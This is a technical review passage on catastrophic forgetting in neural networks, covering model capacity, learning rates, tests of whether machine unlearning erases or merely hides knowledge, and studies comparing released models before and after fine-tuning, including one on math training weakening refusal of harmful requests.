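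A full network might be more sensitive to noise because each weight matters more, but Springer and colleagues show that this sensitivity can also arise where there is plenty of room. They analysed a network of two d × d matrices, which can represent its training task exactly and learns the strongest features first. With noise of variance γ² on every weight, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the loss by about

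(2dγ² − σ)σ

If d is 100 and γ is 0.1, then 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 5 still lowers the loss by 15, but learning one of strength 1 raises the loss by 1, when without noise it would have lowered it by 1. The weak features the network learns late in training add more to its fragility than to its performance.

### Learning rates

Models of the same size that learn equally much can forget different amounts, depending on the learning rate. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models at different rates until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them until all had the same loss on Spanish. The models forgot less if the pretraining rate had been high and the fine-tuning rate was low. A shortage of room can't explain this difference. Lowering the fine-tuning rate had diminishing benefits, though, and training at a tenth of the rate took about ten times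 as many steps. With replay, the models could learn quickly at a high rate without much forgetting.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same effect of the fine-tuning learning rate in four released models with about a billion parameters each. At any given loss on the instruction data, models fine-tuned at higher learning rates scored lower on six general tasks. The main directions of variation in their hidden states had also rotated further from where they were before fine-tuning.

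The researchers explain this by diminishing returns within a single step. Doubling the step's size turns the hidden states about twice as far but less than doubles the improvement in the loss. If a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 1 and a step of size 2 lowers it by 1.6, the larger step causes 25% more turning per unit of improvement. This accounts for the extra change but not for what kind of forgetting it causes, since hidden states can turn a long way without losing information.

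Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues found that this makes a model sharper, meaning that small changes to its weights alter its predictions more. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly at the point where the rate began to fall. They conclude that lowering the rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining.

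The timing is hard to explain by a gradual filling of the weights, but the evidence is correlational, and lowering the learning rate may also let a model store finer detail. The final rate can't be the whole explanation either, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and still found more fragility after longer runs. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports a role for the schedule, because it found that higher peak rates and a shorter period of decline gave a better balance between learning and forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model worse.

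Some reports of severe forgetting may reflect needlessly high learning rates during fine-tuning. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained models on medical calculations and on matching products to shoppers' searches. They note that many earlier studies used learning rates of 0.000005 or 0.00002. A rate of 0.000001 preserved much more general ability and usually gave similar results on the new task.

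They also derive an upper limit on the general loss, k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ, where Δ is the required improvement on the new task, λ is the size of each step (not the penalty strength above), and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. This fits their finding that low learning rates didn't always prevent forgetting, although an upper limit can't show that any loss is unavoidable.

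### How quickly new facts damage old ones

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) attribute forgetting to damaged storage. They taught a transformer with about 44 million parameters the biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Recall of the original facts collapsed within a few hundred steps, and the collapse was worse when there were more new people. Replaying the old biographies helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people didn't cause this damage.

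Lack of room probably didn't cause this collapse. A full network should lose old facts roughly in proportion to the new ones it stores, and this model had learned very little about the new people when the collapse happened.

Zucchet and colleagues argue that new facts corrupt old ones in the feedforward blocks. They found that the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each position, hardly changed, and they reproduced the main results in a small network with no attention. But neither finding rules out overshadowing. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the shift that hid old facts came mainly from changes in what the heads copied, not in their attention patterns, and it also occurred in a model with no attention. Zucchet and colleagues would need to test whether the right answers still ranked first among the old answers.

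*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned twenty updates in sequence. When the model later failed accuracy tests on a fact, the original statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. On facts for which the model failed every strict question, 225 of 327 wrong answers contained material from a later update. Much of the old information had evidently survived in a weakened form, while newer facts replaced it in the answers.

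### How full are current models?

Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 1,900, and according to Marek and colleagues some models have been trained on up to 60,000, well above the 17,000 used for their saturated model. But their saturated model had only 6 million parameters, and nobody has shown that models a thousand times larger saturate at the same ratio.

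*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* provides some evidence from released models. Firat Öncel and colleagues trained six of them further on web pages collected after the models' original training data, then asked them true-or-false questions about events from that later period. The ratios below are approximate, and the other columns give percentages of all the questions.

| Model | Original tokens per parameter | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Net change |
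|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 600 | 25.3 | 13.1 | +12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,900 | 16.0 | 14.2 | +1.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | 20.6 | 15.6 | +5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,000 | 18.1 | 13.2 | +4.9 |
| OLMo2-1B | 4,200 | 21.5 | 16.7 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9,000 | 10.7 | 11.8 | −1.1 |

Models with longer pretraining for their size tended to gain less, as the capacity explanation predicts. The rank correlation on the study's main measure was −0.63, which could easily arise by chance with six models. The models also differed in data and design, and guessing accounts for some of the changed answers.

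None of the six models lost more than about a percentage point on average across 13 general tests. This doesn't prove that they had spare capacity, because 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in earlier collections. The training therefore included a good deal of unplanned replay.

Recall of obscure facts offers less direct evidence. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and found that size explained 91% of the variation in their scores. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size, within the error of the estimate. We would expect this if models had already filled the space available for such facts, but also if developers had improved the training data for reasoning without including obscure facts more often.

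Even a nearly full large model should have room for an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. At 2 bits per parameter, 1% of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model is 160 million bits, enough for the attributes of more than 3 million invented people. Large losses after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples are therefore unlikely to come from a shortage of space, although updates that don't protect old information could still overwrite it. Researchers could measure the spare room directly by teaching a released model random facts while penalising any change in its old predictions, and counting how many bits it stores before its old performance begins to fall.

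## Evidence from attempts to remove knowledge on purpose

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose something it has learned. Developers may want to remove a person's data at that person's request, or knowledge that could help someone cause harm. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data. This is too expensive for large models, so most methods adjust the existing model's weights, for example by training it on wrong labels for the unwanted material.

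If knowledge survives deliberate attempts to erase it, we should be slower to assume that fine-tuning erases it by accident. Unlearning researchers can also compare their model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten, which shows how each test comes out when the knowledge was never there. Studies of fine-tuning often lack this comparison.

### What true absence looks like

Outputs alone can't show that knowledge is gone. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any model, one can build another that gives the same outputs but also contains all the features of the model before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero. In a simpler example, deleting the output unit for one class reduces accuracy on that class to zero but leaves every hidden state unchanged.

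A probe trained on hidden states can partly learn a class from general features, so zero is the wrong target for its score. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed one class at a time from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They then fitted linear probes to the last layer's features, using labelled images of all ten classes.

| Network | Own accuracy on the removed class | Probe accuracy on the removed class |
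|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 94% |
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 0% | 77% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0% | 92% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 75% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned on the other nine classes | 48% | 90% |

Unlearning with random labels left more information in the network than the retrained network contained, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ did not. For a single class of CIFAR-100, the probe scored higher on the retrained network (85%) than on the original (75%), so a high score there doesn't show whether the knowledge survived.

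Relearning speed needs the same comparison. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on whole games but left replies to check out of the loss. When they put those moves back into the loss, the models reached the target level with less than 1% of the training tokens that a new network needed, or up to 7.5% counting the steps that restarted the optimiser. Someone who compared them only with a new network might have concluded that the skill had been hidden, though the models had never been explicitly trained on it.

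Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained an image classifier to give a wrong label whenever a small patch appeared in the picture. They then edited its last layer, which cut the patch's success rate from 95% to 1.5%. One training step on 128 images, eight of them with the patch, raised it to 97%. The same step left a control network that had never learned the patch at 1% to 2%, so the edit had hidden the response without erasing it.

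### Restoring features with a sparse autoencoder

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods by putting features back into the network. They used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection, and then fine-tuned on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used the methods to remove the bird class from the CIFAR-10 model and the petrol pump class from the ImageNette model.

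Their sparse autoencoder, which splits each hidden state into features, kept only the 16 or 32 most active ones. For each feature, the researchers measured how often the images that activated it showed a bird, and how often bird images activated it. They selected the 20 features that scored best on both measures, or 40 for petrol pumps. Deleting these from the original model lowered accuracy on the target class by 83 to 99 points and changed accuracy on the other classes by about half a point at most.

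They then ran the same image through the original and unlearned models. If a selected feature had activation *o* in the original and *u* in the unlearned model, they replaced *u* with

u + 10(o − u)

and let the unlearned model's remaining layers produce an answer. They did this separately at layers 8, 9 and 10 of the transformer. For eight of the 12 methods, accuracy on the removed class rose above 80% at one or more of these layers on both datasets. After unlearning with random labels, for example, accuracy on birds went from zero to 100%. Jang and colleagues concluded that most methods suppress a class without deleting it.

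One of those eight "methods" was retraining without the class, and the intervention raised that model's accuracy on birds from zero to between 96% and 99.6%. The retraining had started from the pretrained weights, and Jang and colleagues attribute the score to features that survived from pretraining. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the model had never been taught to connect those features to the CIFAR-10 label "bird". Perhaps training on the other nine classes lowered the bird output only for hidden states typical of those classes, and the intervention pushed the hidden states so far from them that "bird" became the highest output by default.

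The intervention is strong. If an activation is 5 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned model, a multiplier of 1 would restore it to 5, whereas a multiplier of 10 raises it to 41. The method also shares a weakness with patching in whole hidden states, because the original model's bird features already contain the information that the picture shows a bird. A high score therefore shows that the later layers can turn strong bird features into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned model still computes those features.

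A low score is also ambiguous, because the test can count unlearning as deletion even when every feature has survived. If unlearning changed only the output layer, *o* and *u* would be equal, the formula would change nothing, and accuracy would stay at zero. This may explain why EU-K, the most successful method, scored 0% at every layer. EU-K resets and retrains a network's last layers while the earlier ones stay frozen, so the frozen layers still produce exactly the old features.

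The retrained model is a better baseline than zero. Restoration at layer 8 raised the retrained model's accuracy on petrol pumps to 43%, and only one of the other 11 methods scored higher. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence for suppression than the headline result suggests.

### Amplifying what is already there

Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, avoid copying anything from the original model. They study unwanted associations, such as the one between hair colour and gender in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women. Within each hair colour, they find the direction *u* that best separates the average hidden states for men and women, after partly removing differences due to hair colour itself. They then triple each image's component along it:

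h′ = h + 2(u·(h − μ))u

Here *u* has length 1 and μ is the average hidden state for that hair colour. The model's own classifier takes the result as input. If the classifier no longer uses the association, the amplification should make little difference.

The clearest case is a CelebA model treated with the A-SSD method. Its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 81%, the same as for a model retrained on balanced data. Amplification then lowered this accuracy by 48 points in the treated model and 3 points in the retrained one. Amplifying random directions had almost no effect. The treated model had evidently kept an association that did not show in its ordinary accuracy.

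Some other results are weaker evidence of hiding. On a dataset of land and water birds, two unlearned models still followed the background in nearly half of the pictures where it was misleading, so amplification strengthened an association that was already visible in their predictions. On all three main datasets, probes could recover the unwanted attribute about equally well before and after treatment, yet the drops after amplification ranged from 7 to 48 points. Information can evidently stay recoverable while the classifier comes to depend on it much less.

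### Removing information from intermediate layers

Deeper removal does seem possible. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) attached small extra networks to several stages of an image classifier. At each stage, training pulled the hidden states of unwanted images towards those of images from other classes, while a second loss kept the other classes distinguishable.

They used this method to remove 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a network trained from scratch. They then estimated how much information the network's last three blocks still held about the removed classes, on a scale where 0 matches a retrained network and 1 matches the original. Their method scored 0.05, and nine other methods scored between 0.40 and 0.87. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 73.8%, compared with 76.5% for the original and 77.6% for the retrained network. Removal was less complete on CIFAR-100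 (0.29) and in a transformer (0.48).

On images of the removed classes, the hidden states of a network retrained without those classes had a CKA similarity of 0.86 to the original network's, while the unlearned network's had only 0.39. Unlearning had therefore changed the hidden states far more than leaving the classes out of training did. The 0.86 also confirms that high similarity is poor evidence that knowledge survived, since the retrained network had never seen the classes.

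A layer may also still contain information when a probe on it scores low. Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed from one layer of a small network the directions that distinguished the digit 3. A linear probe on that layer could then explain only 1.4% of the variance in its target, but a probe one layer later could explain 46%. Unless some connection bypassed the edited layer, the information must have remained there in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

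### Facts removed from language models

All of these results except the chess experiment come from image classifiers, whose classes share many features. Unrelated facts, such as dates and birthdays, are better for testing storage.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested three unlearning methods on sets of facts in Llama 3 8B. After unlearning, the model was retrained on four-fifths of the facts and tested on the rest. For knowledge from pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events, it scored at least 88% as high on the held-out facts as the original model did after the same retraining. Some of this accuracy came from guessing, because the questions were multiple-choice. For example, if the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, 88% of that would be about 53%. Chance is 25%, so the unlearned model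 would have recovered about four-fifths of the original's lead over chance.

Two further experiments with invented birthdays show what the test can detect. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31% on the held-out ones after retraining on the others, so the retraining taught it little about them. In the second experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half, so the facts were still in the first half. Suppression lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

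The results were different when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on birthdays and then applied the ordinary unlearning methods. After two of the three methods, retraining brought held-out accuracy to less than 35% of the original model's, which is close to guessing if the original knew nearly all the birthdays. This suggests real erasure, but Deeb and Roger point out that their test could miss hidden facts that are stored in separate places. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, experiments that teach a pretrained model invented facts and then make it forget them may make its older knowledge seem easier to erase than it is.

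Newer studies have also found recoverable knowledge. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports that a model's score on questions about news articles it had unlearned rose from 40 to 58 after training on general instructions, which were unlikely to overlap with the news. The model also got better at answering questions in general, but its score on articles it was meant to remember rose by only 2 points, so general improvement probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

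Relearning can also restore a model's general abilities, which can be a serious problem for tests that use it to detect hidden knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that unlearning had badly damaged. Relearning raised its accuracy on the removed material by 17 points, but its general accuracy also rose from 26% to 55%. Much of the 17-point gain may therefore have come from regaining the ability to answer questions at all.

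Changing only the question avoids this problem. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images. Of the science questions that the model got wrong after unlearning, it answered 25% correctly in all other orders of the answer options, compared with 6% for a retrained model, so its weights must still have held some of the answers. But on a second set of questions, the figures were 9% and 7%, which showed little sign of hidden knowledge.

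Slower relearning does not necessarily mean that knowledge was erased. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), removed facts returned more slowly with a new method than with three common ones, but the new method still fell short of retraining. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) found that more targeted removal delayed recovery but didn't prevent it.

### How far the results apply to fine-tuning

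Unlearning usually trains a model directly against an unwanted output, and changing the readout may be enough to suppress that output. When Gao and colleagues allowed only the last layer to change, every method they tried still reduced accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class targeted for removal to almost zero. Many methods also train on other material to protect the model's remaining abilities, which can preserve features that those abilities share with the unwanted knowledge.

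Ordinary fine-tuning changes whichever weights reduce the loss on the new data, without targeting or protecting the old skill. It may also continue long after the old answers have disappeared. It could therefore overwrite knowledge that would have survived unlearning. Methods such as *Erase at the Core* show that training can remove information when it acts directly on the hidden states, but they do not show that fine-tuning does so by accident.

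In Gao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a network on the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 halved its accuracy on the missing class, but a probe still scored 90%, compared with 77% for a retrained network. Much of what the network had learned about the class therefore survived ordinary fine-tuning as well. However, the network already knew the nine classes, and learning something new might have changed its features more.

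## Evidence from comparing released models before and after further training

Jiang and colleagues explain forgetting as new functions overshadowing old ones. But fine-tuning doesn't have to create new functions. It could also strengthen a function the model already has, connect it to different outputs, or change when it switches on. Developers often release a model both before and after a stage of training, so researchers can compare the two versions.

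### Questions forgotten and questions gained

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 tests, question by question. It counted a question as forgotten if the model got it right before further training and wrong afterwards, and as gained if the reverse was true. Gains and losses can cancel out in an average score. Instruction tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers, corrected for guessing, only from 54.5% to 55.1%, but the model had forgotten 10.8% of the questions and gained 11.4%.

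The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a before training and a′ afterwards, it must have guessed right on (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions at first. The researchers estimate the forgetting due to chance as

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′)

and subtract this from the raw count. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 2%, so raw forgetting of 10% becomes 8%. (The paper's own example says about 6%, which doesn't fit its formula.)

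The formula probably subtracts too little, because it assumes that a model retested on questions it had to guess will do as well on them as on the rest. Suppose a model with 80% accuracy doesn't change at all. It guesses on 26.7% of the questions, and if it guesses afresh, 5% of all its answers will go from right to wrong, but the formula subtracts only 1.3%. As a check, Harmon and colleagues repeated the count using only questions on which two runs of each model agreed, and found similar trends.

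The table gives corrected percentages of all questions. The distilled model learned from worked solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Starting model | Further training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled reasoning | 9.3 | 15.4 |
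| Qwen2.5-32B | Reasoning (QwQ-32B) | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reasoning, small dataset (s1.1) | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reasoning about code | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (OpenMath2) | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Reasoning training caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning but brought larger gains. The heaviest losses followed training on a single subject. In several models the "culture" category was the worst affected, but it contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations.

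Merging a model with its predecessor by averaging their weights didn't reliably help. It slightly improved OpenThinker-7B, whose weights had changed by only 1.8% of their original size. OpenThinker3-7B's weights had changed by about 20%, and its merged version often repeated words or numbers without answering. Merging Qwen2.5-7B with its coding version, whose weights had changed by 87%, led to forgetting of 6% to 15%, depending on the method and the model used for comparison. The tables for this merge appear to mislabel the comparison models, since the paper elsewhere gives the maximum scores they list for other models. Abro and Tahir had better results from averaging, perhaps because their models' weights had changed less.

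These counts can't distinguish erased answers from hidden ones. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge this, and their checks show that the results depend heavily on the prompt. Coding models seemed to have forgotten far more when the prompt contained no worked examples, partly because they embedded their answers in code. Some models trained to reason about code gave a number when the test required a letter. Gains are also ambiguous, because a model may already have stored an answer that it didn't give when prompted. The researchers also gave worked examples to base models (those with pretraining only) but instructions to instruction-tuned models, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the change between two versions.

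### An old circuit with more parts

An early comparison of internal mechanisms found that fine-tuned models reused the ones they already had. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. A prompt described the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in box F", and then asked what one of them contained. The researchers traced the model's answers to a circuit of 72 attention heads. Some heads found the position of the right box in the description and passed it to others, which used it to look up the object.

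They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. They replaced the output of each remaining head with its average and left the feedforward blocks in place.

| Model | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the original circuit's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
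| Fully fine-tuned on arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Arithmetic training had improved the old circuit, which now did better on its own than the whole original model. When the researchers copied the outputs of circuit heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, its performance improved, mainly because the heads carried better information about positions. The researchers also searched the arithmetic-trained models afresh and found larger circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original circuit's heads. Fine-tuning adds no heads, so the extra ones were existing heads that had taken on a role in this task.

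The experiment shows that a circuit can keep its layout while its parts change. It can't show what happens to a forgotten ability, because the ability tested here improved. If another skill had relied on the old outputs of those heads, the same changes might have harmed it.

### Features that only looked new

Crosscoders, which give each feature one vector per model, can be used to look for features that fine-tuning created, but the standard method can produce many false positives. A feature appears to be new if its vector has zero length in the base model but not in the chat model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied the standard method to Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 such features, most of which were artefacts.

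One cause is the penalty on vector length. In a simplified case with a single feature of activation 1, training the crosscoder sets the length d to minimise (b − d)² + λd, where b is the feature's true strength in a model and λ sets the penalty. The minimum is at d = b − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets lengths of 1.5 and 0, so it looks new even though the base model already had it.

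The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept differently for each model, using a single feature for the chat model and a combination of others for the base model. To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated how strongly each supposedly new vector should be added to best reconstruct each model's hidden states. They then divided the base model's strength by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

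They then trained another crosscoder that keeps only the strongest activations and has no separate penalty on length. Most of its chat-only features passed the test. Some responded to harmful requests, others to false statements or to questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

These features also affected behaviour. The researchers took the 3,176 features that this crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model, added either the more specific half or the less specific half to the base model's hidden states, and let the chat model's later layers finish the computation. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the less specific half closed 6%. But over full responses, the part of the hidden states that the crosscoder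 failed to capture mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

Chat training seems to make some differences that a base model's features can't account for. But a crosscoder uses one shared activation for both models, so it can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs. Lindsey and colleagues' earlier comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning used the kind of crosscoder that produced the artefacts, so the few thousand features it found specific to each version may overstate how much fine-tuning added or removed.

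### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before answering. They often backtrack, abandoning one approach and trying another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this behavior in a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Researchers had the base model read the reasoning model's solutions and recorded its hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They subtracted the average hidden state to get a vector. When they added this vector to the reasoning model's hidden states, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector from the reasoning model itself pointed in a similar direction (cosine 0.74) and had about the same effect. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

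The base model therefore already represented something that the reasoning model uses as a cue to backtrack. The vector from the base model didn't directly raise the logits of words such as "wait", so the later layers must have done more than convert the vector into a word. The link between the cue and the behaviour seems to be new. The cue is only part of the mechanism, though, because it was often active when the model didn't backtrack and sometimes absent when it did. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model and call their result an existence proof.

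Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether base models can already carry out the steps of reasoning and only need to learn when to use them. They built a hybrid of each base model and its reasoning version:

1. A small sparse autoencoder sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step.
2. For each kind, the researchers trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.
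3. The base model wrote the solution. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's hidden state determined which vector to add. A small extra network set its strength.

They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closed:

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 97.2%, and the hybrid scored 95.5%, closing 94% of the gap. Across three mathematics tests, hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 8% for the four distilled models. The paper reports 11% for distillation, which matches its results only if the average includes QwQ-32B, a model that had both kinds of training.

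Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation installs new ones. The hybrids left the base model's weights unchanged, so those weights must have supplied most of the ability in the successful ones. Random vectors of the same size lowered accuracy. But the hybrids got more help than their few vectors suggest, because they used the reasoning model at every token. Knowing where a better model would continue differently is useful in itself, and even with randomly chosen kinds of step, the hybrids closed 20% to 28% of the gap between the base and reasoning models.

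The conclusion about distillation is less certain. The distilled models disagreed with their base models more often, so the hybrids needed vectors for 12% to 24% of tokens, compared with 5% to 12% after reinforcement learning. A few vectors may be too crude to reproduce a larger change, whether or not that change involves new mechanisms. The researchers say a better way of finding vectors might recover more.

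Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. Adding vectors to the base model closed none of its gap with the distilled model on two of the three tests and 1% on the third, yet Ward and colleagues found that the base model already had a cue for backtracking. Distillation may have kept such cues and built new computation that responds to them. These results are the best evidence here for new computation, but nobody has traced the circuit.

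### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

If reinforcement learning mostly reuses what a model can already do, we might expect it to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The experiments in *RL's Razor* support this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with many settings for each method. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning kept more of the model's performance on six general tests. The difference was greatest for mathematics.

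Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the new task. The KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image network trained to label an even digit with any even digit and an odd digit with any odd digit. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. For example, if the image network already tends to answer "2" for an 8, reinforcement learning can reward that answer, while supervised fine-tuning may train it to answer "4" instead.

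Reinforcement learning's advantage doesn't depend on the algorithm itself. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the image network's existing predictions, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting.

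Later results are less clear. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between released reasoning models trained by the two methods. Those models differed in their starting points and data, which could hide a real effect, but the choice of method evidently mattered less than these other differences. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether KL divergence predicts how much safety training a model forgets while it learns mathematics. The correlation was strongly positive in two models (0.89 and 0.70), weak in a third (0.13) and strongly negative in a fourth (−0.80). Each correlation was based on only eight points in training.

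Even a reliable link would provide little evidence about mechanism, because KL divergence compares outputs. A smaller change in behaviour could result from less overwriting, less overshadowing or both.

### When new skills use old parts

Yan and colleagues looked for a more direct conflict between reasoning and safety. After they fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, the rate of harmful responses to harmful requests rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Training on a simple copying task that used the same mathematics questions caused almost no change, so exposure to the questions alone wasn't enough to cause the increase.

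To find neurons involved in safety, researchers compared a model's activations on harmful requests with its activations on versions reworded so that it would refuse. Switching off the neurons most associated with refusal raised the rate of harmful responses by 13 points, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 2. Switching off the refusal neurons also reduced accuracy on mathematics by 18 points, compared with 7 for random neurons. Refusal and mathematics therefore seem to share parts of the network. But neurons that respond strongly may matter for many tasks, and the comparison with random neurons doesn't control for this.

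The researchers then measured how these neurons changed during training. Let s be the average drop in activation on harmful requests and m the average rise on mathematics problems, both scaled by the size of the activations. Their score is

2sm / (s + m)

which is high only if both changes are large. Its correlation with the increase in harmful responses averaged 0.65 over four models, ranging from 0.30 to 0.89. For random neurons it averaged 0.06.

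This looks more like interference than masking, because the neurons that support refusal change as the model learns mathematics. The score can't prove it, though, because it averages over a group of neurons, so some could lose activity on harmful requests while different ones gain it on mathematics. A model that had simply stopped refusing would also show less activity in neurons associated with refusal. Training on solutions that relied on easy confirmation or familiar shortcuts raised the rate of harmful responses by about 15 points, compared with 2 for solutions edited to avoid these habits. A new habit of looking for reasons to go along with a request could overshadow refusal without damaging it.

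Reuse nevertheless complicates the overshadowing hypothesis. If fine-tuning adds a separate competitor, or a wrapper that applies a further step to the old skill's output, removing it should bring the old skill back intact. But if the new skill uses the old skill's parts, training may adjust those parts to suit the new skill. For example, if training lengthens a feature's vector to give the new task a stronger signal, old readouts may no longer fit, as in Masip and colleagues' toy model. Removing the new skill's readout wouldn't correct that mismatch.

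Fine-tuning may alter a network's existing parts less when they already suit the new task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on the distances and other spatial relations between 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random starting weights and data order. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each one to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Nearly all learned the training examples, but their accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. The weights of models that generalised poorly tended to change more during fine-tuning (r = −0.40).

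When Yang and Park penalised changes to the hidden states, only models whose representations already suited the task could still learn it well. The others had evidently fitted the examples by reshaping what they had learned in pretraining. But the researchers measured forgetting in four models, and the penalty reduced it only in the one that generalised best, so altered representations may not have been the main reason the other three forgot.
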